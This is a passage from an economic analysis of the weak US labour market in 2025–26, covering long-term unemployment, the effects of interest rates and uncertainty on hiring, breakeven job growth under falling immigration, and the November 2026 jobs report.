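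Employers' assumptions could be part of the reason. Kroft and colleagues found that a long spell of unemployment did less harm in cities with high unemployment, where employers learn little from it because many good workers are also searching. Cederlöf and Roman found about 50% more duration dependence in tight local markets. With national unemployment near 4%, an employer may think that anyone capable should have found a job by now, even though hiring is slow. That would make a low-hire, low-fire market unusually hard on the long-term unemployed. However, neither study covers the years since 2023, and Cederlöf and Roman's Swedish estimates suggest a small effect.

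### Is the rising share a false signal?

Berger argues that the 12.2-week median and the 28% share are misleading, and that they actually indicate an improving market. Almost all of the fall in unemployment over the year to November 2026 was among people who had been searching for 14 weeks or less, while unemployment of 15 weeks or longer "hasn't budged".

The long-term share rises when short-term unemployment falls and the number of long-term unemployed people stays the same. If 1.9 million people are long-term unemployed, they make up 26% of 7.3 million unemployed people but 27.5% of 6.9 million. The median duration of unemployment rises for the same reason. If five people have been searching for 2, 4, 10, 20 and 40 weeks, the median is 10 weeks. If the newest job seeker finds work, the median for the other four is 15 weeks, although nobody is worse off.

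The Bureau's counts confirm Berger's arithmetic. The table compares the past year with a similar period in the previous expansion, in millions of people. It uses three-month averages to reduce noise and avoid the disrupted survey of late 2025.

| Time unemployed | Jul–Sep 2016 | Aug–Oct 2017 | Change | Jul–Sep 2025 | Aug–Oct 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 weeks | 4.67 | 4.19 | −10% | 4.49 | 4.01 | −11% |
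| 15–26 weeks | 1.17 | 1.02 | −13% | 1.17 | 1.19 | +2% |
| 27 weeks or more | 1.95 | 1.66 | −15% | 1.85 | 1.95 | +5% |

Berger is right that the higher share in 2026 does not mean the market got worse. Long-term unemployment was about 1.1% of the labour force in both December 2025 and November 2026. In 2016–17, however, long-term unemployment fell even faster than short-term unemployment. This time it rose slightly, although short-term unemployment fell by about the same proportion as it did then.

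The short-term figures suggest why. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, a rough guide to how many have just become unemployed, fell by 11% over the past year, and so did the number unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks. If people had been finding work faster, the second number should have fallen by more than the first. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fewer people becoming unemployed, the "low-fire" half of the market, and little from better hiring. The number unemployed for 5 to 14 weeks did drop sharply in October, to 1.74 million, which may be the start of faster job finding or just noise.

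Besides weak hiring, a greater willingness to keep searching may be keeping the long-term count from falling, since by O'Trakoun's measure long-term unemployed people are about as likely to find work now as they were in 2016–17. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks fell from an average of 2.25 million in the first half of 2026 to 2.06 million from July to October, but this drop cannot have lowered the long-term count yet, because anyone who became unemployed in July could not reach 27 weeks until January 2027. If Berger's optimism is justified, the long-term count should start to fall in early 2027. If the count doesn't fall then, people who have already been searching for a long time are probably finding it even harder to leave unemployment.

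The false-signal argument applies only to the past year. Between February 2023 and December 2025, the number of long-term unemployed people rose by 83%, while the number of other unemployed people rose by 13%. Because both numbers rose, falling short-term unemployment cannot explain the increase in the long-term share over that period. This longer rise justifies the concern of the think tank Demos, which in *Congress Can't Fix Affordability While Overlooking the Long-Term Unemployed* (2026) calls the 28% figure worrying and stresses that the share has been climbing for more than three years.

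### Who the long-term unemployed are

Layoffs account for only part of long-term unemployment. Figures for December 2025 in Multi-Housing News' *2025 Employment Update* (2026) imply that about 510,000 of the long-term unemployed had permanently lost a job and about 200,000 were looking for their first. Most of the rest had quit, finished a temporary job or returned to the labour force. The share out of work for six months or more was almost the same among permanent job losers (27.3%) as among new entrants (27.7%).

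Older unemployed people are usually more likely than young ones to have been out of work for six months or more. In 2009, 39.4% of older unemployed people had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, compared with 23.3% of young ones, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010). Young people are more likely to become unemployed, but they leave unemployment sooner.

Demos reports that unemployed Black workers in 2025 had been looking for work longer than unemployed white workers, with a median of 12.7 weeks compared with 9.3. The averages were 27 and about 22 weeks, more than twice the medians, because a minority of people had been looking for much longer than the rest.

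The long-term unemployed may now include more people who would once have found work quickly. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) compare workers who tend to hold stable jobs (the primary sector) with those who are often unemployed (the secondary sector). Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points in the primary sector and by 2 in the secondary sector. This fits the San Francisco Fed's finding that unemployed graduates' chances of finding work fell most. However, secondary workers still make up most of the unemployed. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) also attribute at most about a third of the overall fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment to workers in occupations highly exposed to AI.

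### What a long search costs

In most states unemployment benefits last no more than 26 weeks, as Bhagia notes, so many people lose them just as they begin to count as long-term unemployed. A federal programme can extend benefits in states with high unemployment, and the government has added temporary extensions in recessions, but people still looking for work when their benefits end are unlikely to get either while unemployment is 4%. Demos warns that new work requirements could also cause people to lose food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

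The National Association of Manufacturers' *More People Are Staying Unemployed Longer* quotes a description of the six-month mark as "a critical cliff when it comes to finding a job". The evidence is better for a sudden drop in income at that point than for one in job prospects. Bhagia finds that an individual's chances of finding a job hold steady after benefits run out, and O'Trakoun finds that job-finding rates are stable between six months and a year of unemployment.

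Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026) describes two people at different stages of a job search. Matthew John, a 44-year-old environmental educator in Kentucky, lost his job at the end of June 2026 when federal funding for his programme ran out. If he has been looking only since then, he will join the long-term unemployed in early January. Isaia Butler, 23, of California, was out of work for six or eight months and applied online without success. He then took a free car mechanics course, brought a paper résumé to a Chevrolet dealership and had a job a week later. If he stopped applying for jobs for more than four weeks during the course, he would have been classified as out of the labour force in the household survey, which could have lowered the long-term unemployment count before he found work.

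## Interest rates and employers' caution

Employers may be hiring less because high interest rates have made extra staff unprofitable. Or extra staff may still look profitable on average, but employers are waiting until they know more about tariffs, sales or the economy. Employers who expect less profit from their workers have a reason to hire fewer people and lay off more, while those who are unsure have a reason to do less of both.

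### How higher interest rates reduce hiring

The Federal Reserve's policy rate is the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When it rises, most other borrowing becomes more expensive. A restaurant chain that had planned to borrow for ten new branches might open only six and hire fewer cooks. Households facing higher mortgage and car-loan payments buy fewer houses and cars, so builders and carmakers need fewer workers. Even a firm without debts has a reason to hire less, because recruiting and training someone costs money now and pays off later, and a higher interest rate makes it more attractive to leave that money in the bank.

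Employers can shrink their workforce for some time without layoffs by not replacing workers who quit. In October 2026, 2.1% of workers quit. At that rate, a firm that replaced nobody would shrink by 5% in less than three months and by more than a fifth in a year. Employ America's *Recessions are Mostly Driven by Lower Hiring* (2023) uses JOLTS data to argue that employers cut jobs in downturns mainly by hiring less.

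The effect of interest rates on hiring is hard to measure because the Federal Reserve tends to raise rates when the economy is strong. Graves, Huckfeldt and Swanson (2023), in *The Labor Demand and Labor Supply Channels of Monetary Policy*, address this problem by studying monetary policy surprises. They measured how far interest-rate futures moved in short windows around Federal Reserve announcements and speeches by its chair from 1988 to 2019. Little else is likely to have moved futures in those windows. They then used monthly data going back to 1978 to estimate what happened to the labour market after these surprises.

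A surprise that raised the yield on two-year government bonds by 0.25 percentage points had almost no immediate effect on job openings, but eventually reduced them by about 2.5%. Unemployment rose by a little under 0.2 percentage points. The share of unemployed people who found work each month fell, and the share of employed people who became unemployed rose by just under 0.03 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%. Both shares changed most after about a year and a half.

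These results support the idea that higher rates reduce hiring, but not the idea that hiring falls long before job loss rises. They imply that the rate increases of 2022 and 2023 should have caused more people to lose their jobs. Figura and Waller found that job loss instead fell slightly at first, so something else must have protected existing workers.

Graves and colleagues also found that after a surprise rise in interest rates, fewer people quit to leave work altogether and more people outside the labour force started looking for a job. Without these responses, employment would have fallen about twice as much. Higher rates can therefore also make work harder to find by leaving fewer vacated jobs to refill and by adding job seekers.

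### Does the timing fit?

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to 5.25–5.5% in July 2023 and kept it there for 14 months. It then cut the rate by a full point between September and December 2024, and another 0.75 points between September and December 2025. In September 2026 it raised the rate for the first time since 2023, reversing the last of those cuts. *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026) attributes the decision to persistent inflation, which an energy price surge had made worse. Traders expected a further rise, to 4–4.25%, at the 8–9 December meeting, according to *Fed rate hike seen next week, with two on tap in 2027* (Reuters, 2026).

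The table sets the policy rate beside openings and hires. The hires rates in the first three rows are annual averages.

| | Policy rate at end of month | Openings rate | Hires rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 0.25–0.5% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| January 2025 | 4.25–4.5% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| December 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| October 2026 | 3.75–4% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The fall in job openings fits the interest-rate explanation fairly well. Irwin reports that the openings rate was last above 4.6% in May 2024, four months before the first interest-rate cut. At least 2.9 points of the 3.5-point fall therefore happened while the policy rate was rising or at its peak. The fall also began eight months before ChatGPT's release. The economists Iscenko and Millet use the timing of the rate rises to argue against AI as the cause.

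Interest rates cannot fully explain why job openings began to fall when they did. Openings peaked in the month of the first rate rise, but Graves and colleagues found that openings take several months to respond. Mortgage rates had begun to climb a little earlier, in anticipation of the rise, which accounts for some of the difference in timing. Part of the early decline probably reflected the end of the rush to rehire after the pandemic.

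Hiring after the rate cuts is harder to explain. By December 2025 the policy rate was 1.75 percentage points below its peak, yet hiring had not recovered. One reason may be that cuts take time to affect hiring. If they take as long as rises do, the late-2024 cuts would have had their greatest effect around the middle of 2026, and the late-2025 cuts would not have theirs until 2027. The recovery in openings during 2026 fits that timing, but the hires rate has risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

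Another possible reason is that borrowing stayed expensive. The policy rate was never above 2.5% in 2019. Households and firms mostly borrow at longer-term rates, which may not fall when the policy rate does. The 30-year mortgage rate went above 7% after the September 2026 rise, according to Liezel Once's *CFO survey signals rising rate fears as small firm stress mounts* (2026).

### Were interest rates still holding back hiring in 2026?

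Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, says in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive", meaning tight enough to hold back the economy. He notes that credit has been flowing freely, particularly to businesses. Many economists agree. The National Association for Business Economics surveyed 151 of its members in early September for its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), and nearly half called monetary policy too stimulative.

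Inflation supports their view. Prices rose by 3.8% over the year to October, so a policy rate of just under 4% was close to zero after inflation. A firm that can raise its prices at that pace repays its loans in money that is worth less. If Warsh is right, interest rates may explain why hiring weakened, but not why it was still weak in late 2026.

The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, collected answers from 517 financial executives in August and September 2026. Financial constraints kept 20% of small firms, but only about 10% of larger ones, from covering costs or pursuing new opportunities. Across the whole sample, 12% of firms were leaving jobs unfilled or cutting staff, and over half of those, or about one in 15 of all firms, blamed financial constraints. Those constraints may have come from poor sales or rising costs rather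 than interest rates.

CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes that month's job losses as a sign that employers may be hiring less because of interest rates and inflation. September's interest rate rise is unlikely to have contributed much, because it was small and came only two months earlier, and rate rises usually take longer than that to affect employment. Reuters puts the average gain over the latest three months at 47,000 jobs a month, within the range that economists consider sufficient.

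### The St. Louis Fed's case for the business cycle

In a June 2026 St. Louis Fed article, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that young people are struggling to find work mainly because of the business cycle, the economy's ordinary swings between strong and weak demand. They reason that young people usually need a new opening to get into work, so they lose out first when employers become cautious and cut openings.

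Rodgers and Kassens date the peak of the labour market to April 2023. Since then the share of 18- to 24-year-olds in work has fallen substantially, while the share of 25- to 64-year-olds in work has changed little. Among college graduates entering the labour market, the share in work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points nationally and by 7.7 points in the St. Louis Fed's district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six nearby states. More of these graduates are unemployed, and slightly fewer are in the labour force. The results were similar in a group of seven other states and Washington, D.C., so local conditions around St. Louis are unlikely to be the cause.

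The comparison shows who loses when hiring slows, but it does not explain why hiring slowed. Young people would have lost ground in the same way if employers had cut entry-level openings because of AI, or because fewer older workers were quitting. The evidence for the business cycle would be stronger if losses were larger in the places and industries most sensitive to interest rates, but the article does not examine whether they were.

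If the losses are cyclical, young people's employment should improve during the 2026 recovery as openings rise and unemployment falls. Berger's rough estimate suggests that any improvement would be small, since it implies that returning to 3.4% unemployment would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the hires rate.

### Why uncertain employers wait

An employer can be optimistic and still have a good reason not to hire yet. Suppose recruiting and training a designer costs a firm $20,000. After pay, the designer's work brings in $5,000 this year and a larger amount next year. The firm can hire now, or it can give up the $5,000 and decide next year.

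| Gain next year | Hire now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 30 | 5 + 30 − 20 = 15 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| 60 or 0, with equal odds | 5 + 30 − 20 = 15 | ½ × (60 − 20) = 20 |

If the gain is certain, the firm should hire now. If it is uncertain, the firm should wait, even though the average gain is still 30. Waiting gives up 5 but avoids a 50% chance of wasting 20, which saves 10 on average. If *p* is the chance that next year's gain is zero, and the average stays at 30, waiting yields 10 + 20*p*. This is more than the 15 from hiring now only if *p* is above 25%.

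Uncertainty gives a firm reason to wait only if what it learns could change its decision and the cost of hiring is hard to recover. If next year's gain will be either 35 or 25, the firm will want the designer in both cases, so it loses 5 by waiting and gains nothing. If the firm could get its 20 back when the gain turned out to be zero, hiring now would yield 25. US employers can usually dismiss people at will, so most of what they stand to lose on a bad hire is the money and time spent on recruitment and training.

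The same reasoning can stop a firm from laying someone off. Suppose a machinist costs a factory 5 more this year than their work brings in. If the factory is certain to gain nothing next year from keeping the machinist, it should lay them off now, for a result of 0 instead of −5.

Now suppose that next year's gain is equally likely to be 40 or −40, so the average is still zero. A factory that keeps the machinist loses 5 this year, gains 40 next year if business is good, and can lay the machinist off if it is bad. The average result is −5 + ½ × 40, or 15. A factory that lays the machinist off now and pays 20 for a replacement if business is good averages ½ × (40 − 20), or 10. The factory therefore does better by keeping a worker it does not currently need, a practice called labour hoarding.

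Caution can thus reduce hiring and layoffs at the same time, which higher interest rates alone usually do not do. But employers who wait can be expected to act eventually. Each year of waiting costs the firm in the first example another 5, and it hires once it learns that the gain will be 60. Uncertainty should therefore delay hiring more than it reduces it, and a burst of hiring should follow when the uncertainty clears.

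### Tariffs and policy uncertainty

The clearest recent case is the spring of 2025, when the Trump administration announced, raised and suspended tariffs within weeks. Between 14 and 25 April, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked nearly 1,000 executives how uncertainty about tariffs, taxes, government spending, monetary policy or regulation had affected their firms' hiring plans for the next six months (*Uncertainty over (Trade) Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs*, 2025).

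Forty per cent of the executives planned to hire less because of it. The average expected reduction in hiring was 13% across all firms, including those that planned no change. More than 5% of firms planned to cut hiring by at least 90%, effectively a freeze. Among those who had changed their plans, tariffs were by far the most common concern, followed by monetary policy. The average reduction ranged from 11% to 17% across industries and was largest in manufacturing, trade and transport.

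The hires rate averaged 3.3% in 2025. If the uncertainty had reduced all hiring by 13% for the whole year, the rate would have been about 3.8% without it, almost the same as in 2019. That is hard to believe, because hiring was already weak before the tariffs. The openings rate had fallen to 4.5% by January 2025, and it fell by only another half a percentage point that year, a seventh of the total decline from its peak.

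The survey's wording may also have led executives to overstate the effect of uncertainty. The question named uncertainty as a possible cause, and an executive who was hiring less because they expected tariffs to raise costs could easily have described that as uncertainty, even if they weren't waiting to find out what the tariffs would be.

*Effects of Tariff Uncertainty on the Outlook of Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2025), a Boston Fed study, tried to separate the two. It surveyed about 600 firms with up to 500 workers in each of three rounds, in December 2024, February 2025 and late April 2025. Each firm gave the lowest, highest and most likely tariff it expected over the coming year, and the study used the spread of those answers to measure uncertainty. From December to April, uncertainty rose from 5.8 to 13.4 percentage points among importers and from 7.4 to 11.8 among other firms.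 Firms that were less sure about tariffs were also less sure about their own investment and staffing, especially if they were importers.

In an experiment in April, the economists also asked randomly chosen firms to imagine that their business had become either more or less uncertain, with everything else unchanged, including the tariffs they paid. Firms that imagined less uncertainty said they would be more likely to add staff. Firms that imagined more uncertainty did not become much more pessimistic. The economists suggest that uncertainty may already have had most of its effect by April, or that easy credit softened it. Both explanations are plausible, but the firms were responding to imagined situations, and the economists did not check how many people the firms later hired.

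The share of firms that expected trade policy to hurt their hiring fell during 2025. In the Richmond Fed's *Optimism Among CFOs Falls Amid Concerns about Tariffs, Uncertainty* (2025), about a quarter of 400 firms said in February and March that changes in trade policy would hurt their hiring that year. By August and September the share was roughly 20%, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Report Increased Optimism as Uncertainty Fades* (2025). However, the Atlanta Fed's *How Long Will Tariff-Related Uncertainty Last* (2025) found in June that seven in ten executives faced some uncertainty about tariffs or trade policy. Most firms that were unsure about tariffs apparently did not expect them to affect hiring.

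The same surveys show that few employers have stopped filling jobs. About 15% of firms were leaving positions open or laying people off in the third quarter of 2025, and 17% in the fourth. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025) reports that 40% of firms were hiring for new positions and over half were hiring replacements, and that uncertainty about demand was the most common reason for holding back or cutting in the fourth quarter. By early 2026, 58.6% of the firms that were holding back or cutting cited financial constraints, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026). Firms could give more than one reason, so caution had not necessarily faded, but lack of money had become at least as important.

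### Labour hoarding and overhiring

Employers had a particular reason to hoard labour after 2022. They had competed for scarce workers in 2021 and 2022, and many had waited months to fill jobs. In the machinist example, a higher cost of rehiring gives the employer more reason to keep the machinist through a slow year.

Job loss typically rises when openings fall, according to the Dallas Fed, so low layoffs after a large fall in openings need an explanation. Some forecasters expected layoffs to stay low this time. *Monetary tightening, the likelihood of a 'soft landing' and the Beveridge curve* (2023) quotes a Bank of England forecast from February 2023 that weak demand for labour in Britain was more likely than usual to reduce vacancies instead of increasing redundancies.

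There is also some evidence that employers still worry about finding replacements for workers they lose. Chief financial officers named the quality and availability of labour among their top concerns in late 2025 and again in early 2026, when hiring was very weak. Very few of them expected to lay anyone off.

Employers who hoard workers they do not fully need tend to shorten those workers' hours or get less output from each of them. In September 2026 Warsh described productivity growth as strong and said that weekly hours had been increasing. Firms were therefore unlikely to still have large numbers of underused workers, although new technology could have raised productivity enough to hide some hoarding. The evidence fits better with employers using their existing staff more fully before recruiting, which would keep hiring low early in a recovery.

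A related explanation is that some firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have been shrinking since by not replacing those who leave. This explanation is plausible for 2023, particularly in technology, but the effect should not have lasted until 2026. If a firm has 10% more staff than it needs and loses 2.1% of them a month, the surplus disappears in five months if it replaces nobody, ten months if it replaces half of those who leave, and about 20 months if it replaces three-quarters. A surplus from the end of 2022 would therefore have disappeared by the autumn of 2024 in most firms. Technology is also too small an industry to account for much of the national decline.

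### Testing for caution

A fair test of whether caution explains low hiring needs a measure of employers' uncertainty that is separate from the hiring and layoff figures. If the only evidence that employers are nervous is that hiring has fallen, or the only evidence that they are hoarding workers is that layoffs have not risen, the explanation is circular.

Each month the Atlanta Fed asks firms about the range of possible changes in their own employment over the next 12 months, and turns the answers into an index that is higher when firms are less sure. The table compares the index's annual averages, calculated from the monthly figures in the Atlanta Fed's *Business Uncertainty* (2026), with the hires rate.

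| | Uncertainty about own employment | Hires rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 4.9 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 4.3 | 3.3% |

Firms were less sure about their future employment in the hiring boom of 2022 than in the weak market of 2025. The index of this uncertainty also barely changed after the tariff announcements. It was 4.5 in both January and April 2025, far below its peak of 6.0 in June 2020. The Atlanta Fed put it at 4.3 in May 2026.

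This is evidence against a large role for caution, but the index has a weakness, because it measures firms' uncertainty about their own future headcount, which they control. An employer who has frozen hiring because of confusion about tariffs may be quite sure how many people the firm will employ next year. In 2022, by contrast, firms were trying to grow quickly and did not know how many workers they could find.

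Surveys of confidence are even less useful for this purpose, because they measure optimism and pessimism rather than uncertainty. An executive who is certain that sales will fall is pessimistic but has no reason to wait. Different surveys can also give conflicting results. Peck (2026), in *CEO confidence drops into negative territory*, describes an index of chief executives' confidence that fell from nearly 60 in early 2025 to 34 around the time of the April tariffs, and stood at 46 in October 2026. A reading below 50 means that pessimists outweigh optimists. A month earlier, Brown and Irwin (2026), in *CEO confidence in the economy at a 4-year high*, had reported optimism on another measure.

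Data on individual firms would allow better tests. If uncertainty about tariffs reduced hiring in 2025, payroll records should show that importers cut hiring more than similar firms with domestic suppliers, even after accounting for the tariffs they paid. Hiring should also have fallen more in jobs that take months to learn than in jobs that take a day, because employers lose more on a bad hire when training is long. Industry figures offer mixed evidence on the effect of training. Between 2022 and 2025, the hires rate fell by a third in manufacturing, but also by almost a quarter in leisure and hospitality, where training is usually short.

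If employers postponed hiring in April 2025 until they knew what the tariffs would be, hiring should have rebounded once they knew, but the hires rate was only 3.4% in October 2026. They may still be waiting, since trade policy never fully settled. In September 2026 a trade war with Canada was escalating, and President Trump was threatening to cut off trade with other countries unless interest rates came down. Some employers may also be waiting to see what AI will do. But waiting becomes a less plausible explanation the longer hiring stays low, because employers who wait have to turn away more and more work.

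## Slower labour-force growth and the long decline in turnover

Hiring can be low even when demand for workers is adequate. If the labour force stops growing, the country needs few extra jobs to keep people employed, and if workers stay longer in their jobs, employers have fewer departures to replace. Both changes are under way in the United States, and the decline in turnover began first. Labour-force growth averaged 0.6% to 1.2% a year from the 1990s to the 2010s and has since moved towards zero, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market*.

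### Breakeven job growth

Breakeven job growth is the monthly rise in employment that keeps the unemployment rate constant. If *N* is the number of adults (people aged 16 and over), *p* the share of them in the labour force (the participation rate) and *u* the unemployment rate, employment is *N* × *p* × (1 − *u*). If *p* and *u* stay the same while the adult population grows by Δ*N*, employment has to grow by Δ*N* × *p* × (1 − *u*).

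This is employment as the household survey measures it. The monthly jobs figure comes from the payroll survey, which leaves out most self-employed people but counts someone with two jobs twice. Yusuf Mercan of the Kansas City Fed therefore multiplies the result by 0.976, the ratio of payroll to household employment in September 2025:

breakeven = Δ*N* × *p* × (1 − *u*) × 0.976

With Mercan's values for participation (62.3%) and unemployment (4.4%), every 100,000 additional adults require about 58,000 additional jobs.

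Immigration is the hardest part to predict. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026), published in March, compared several projections for 2026. In the lowest, 77,000 more people would leave the country each month than enter it. In the highest, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), net immigration would add 48,000 people a month. The results imply that 16th birthdays, minus deaths, add about 102,000 adults a month, which gives this worked example:

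| Per month | Low immigration | High immigration |
|---|---|---|
| 16th birthdays minus deaths | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| Net immigration | −77,000 | 48,000 |
| Growth in adult population | 25,000 | 150,000 |
| Growth in labour force (× 0.623) | 15,600 | 93,500 |
| Growth in employed people (× 0.956) | 14,900 | 89,300 |
| Breakeven job growth (× 0.976) | about 15,000 | about 87,000 |

A gain of 50,000 jobs a month would lower unemployment in the first case and raise it in the second.

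The example holds participation constant, but participation falls as the population ages because people over 55 are less likely to work. There are about 275 million adults, so a fall in participation of 0.1 percentage points over a year removes about 275,000 people from the labour force and lowers breakeven job growth by about 21,000 a month.

### Immigration and the current estimates

Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson estimate in Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026) that net migration was negative in 2025 and will probably stay negative in 2026. Gooding (2026) gives their range for 2025 as −260,000 to −70,000 in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*. The main cause was a fall in arrivals, from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025.

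*U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026) reports projected net migration of −890,000 to −340,000 for 2026. Births should exceed deaths by about 500,000, so at the midpoint of that range the population would shrink by roughly 115,000. The labour force could still grow, because the people joining it now were born at least 16 years ago. With participation constant, the formula gives breakeven job growth of 16,000 to 43,000 a month for this range of migration.

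Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, collected these estimates:

| | Breakeven jobs per month | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 | Projections from September 2025 |
| Oxford Economics | 50,000 | August 2026 |
| Bank of America | 20,000 | December 2026 |
| Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 | December 2026 |
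| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 | April 2026 |
| Dallas Fed | −3,000 | Average for August–December 2025 |

The highest estimate relies on the oldest immigration figures. The Dallas Fed's estimate is the lowest, largely because of how it treats participation. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou put breakeven at about 30,000 at the end of 2025 if participation is constant, and near zero if participation continues its recent decline.

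That choice affects the diagnosis because some people leave the labour force when they reach retirement age and others because they can't find a job. If the second group is large, a breakeven figure based on actual participation will count the effects of weak demand as a fall in supply, and a poor labour market will look balanced. Cheremukhin and colleagues acknowledge that the two are difficult to separate in real time. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) instead uses the long-term trend in participation, which reduces this problem but has to be estimated.

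Errors in population figures also affect estimates of breakeven job growth. The CBO first projected net immigration of 175,000 a month for 2025 and later cut this to 34,000, which lowers the breakeven estimate by about 82,000 jobs a month. The Chicago Fed finds that breakeven estimates for the immigration surge of 2022–24 differ by up to 66,000 jobs a month depending on the edition of the population data used.

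### The jobs report for November 2026

Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. Wolfers found only one earlier quarter since 2000 in which unemployment fell while job growth was this weak. Carl Weinberg took the report as a sign of full employment, but Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak", according to Rainey.

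In the household survey, employment rose by 22,000 and the labour force shrank by 178,000, so unemployment fell by 200,000. Nearly all of that fall came from the smaller labour force.

Slow population growth cannot explain a change that large in one month. If breakeven job growth is 20,000, a loss of 6,000 jobs should have raised unemployment by about 0.02 percentage points. Unemployment instead fell by 0.11 points, which would require breakeven growth of about −190,000 in November, far below any estimate in the table. Berger attributes the rest to noise. A month earlier, when payrolls had jumped and the household figures were only decent, Berger predicted that the household figures would catch up and payroll growth would slow.

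The six months to November provide a longer and better test. Employers added 58,000 jobs a month, and the unemployment rate fell by 0.27 percentage points. If breakeven job growth is 20,000 a month, the formula predicts a fall of 0.14 points. At −3,000 it predicts a fall of 0.22 points, and at 77,000 it predicts a slight rise. The lower estimates fit better, but sampling error in the unemployment rate is too large to show which estimate is right.

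Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos of the Federal Reserve Board calculate in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) that when breakeven employment growth is close to zero, job losses are almost as likely as gains in any month. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes a warning that job losses as large as 100,000 "would not be unusual".

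Frequent job losses could still do harm if they frightened households and firms into spending less. *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility* (de Soyres, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in US states around the national recessions that began between 1980 and 2007. The states with the slowest population growth lost jobs in about 40% of months, nearly twice the share in the fastest-growing states, but unemployment rose by about the same amount in both groups during recessions. Across up to 118 recessions in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, unemployment rose less where population growth had been slower. The economists caution that the foreign cases mostly involve gradual ageing, while the US slowdown owes much to a sudden change in immigration.

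### Did the labour force shrink by a million?

Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year to November 2026, and Wolfers writes that it has been shrinking since January 2025. Berger calculates that it grew by 337,000, although all three rely on the household survey.

They disagree because new population totals create a break in the survey's figures each January. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the latest change lowered the estimated number of adults by only 231,000, but it removed 1.5 million men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and added 1.3 million women, many of them 65 or over. Men aged 25 to 54 are far more likely to work than women over 65, so the estimated labour force fell by 1.4 million.

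The adjustment corrects errors that built up after April 2020, but the official series puts the whole correction between December 2025 and January 2026. Adding the 1.4 million back turns the published decline of 1 million into growth of about 400,000. For a more careful comparison, Berger uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026), which carries the correction back through earlier years, and finds growth of 337,000.

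Berger's figure is better because the million-person decline compares numbers from two different population bases. Breakeven job growth would be about −78,000 a month if the labour force had shrunk by a million, but is about 26,000 if it grew by 337,000. The same population adjustment lowered the participation rate by 0.4 percentage points, so comparing November's 61.8% with figures from 2025 exaggerates how many people have given up work or stopped looking for it.

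The Census Bureau will publish new population estimates within weeks, and Berger accepts that they could show that the labour force did shrink. Even on the current figures, its growth has slowed sharply, from more than 1 million people in the previous year.

### Waller's case that demand was weak

Some economists thought that slower labour-force growth could not account for the labour market's weakness in 2025. In *Labor Market Data* (Waller, 2026), a speech given on 23 February, the Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller pointed out that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, about 15,000 a month. He expected later revisions to show that employment had fallen over the year, which had happened only twice since 1945 outside a recession.

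Waller accepted that lower immigration had reduced the number of jobs the country needed, and that low layoffs made slow hiring "not as bad as it looks". But he said the labour force had grown by 2.9 million, far more than payrolls, so job creation close to zero indicated a "weak, and fragile" market.

The estimate that the labour force grew by 2.9 million is almost certainly too high. If it had grown by that much while employment rose by 0.2 million, the unemployment rate would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points. It rose from 4.1% in December 2024 to 4.4% a year later. The published labour-force series also has a break in January 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted population totals that the Census Bureau had revised upwards. Berger's corrected series implies growth of just over 1 million in the year to November 2025.

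Waller's conclusion about 2025 still holds after the correction. Labour-force growth of 1 million a year requires about 78,000 new jobs a month, five times as many as employers added. The rise in unemployment also means that job growth fell short of breakeven, and the Chicago Fed likewise finds that payroll growth was below breakeven in 2025. Cheremukhin and colleagues see a balanced market from late 2025, but their estimate depends on treating the fall in participation as a fall in labour supply.

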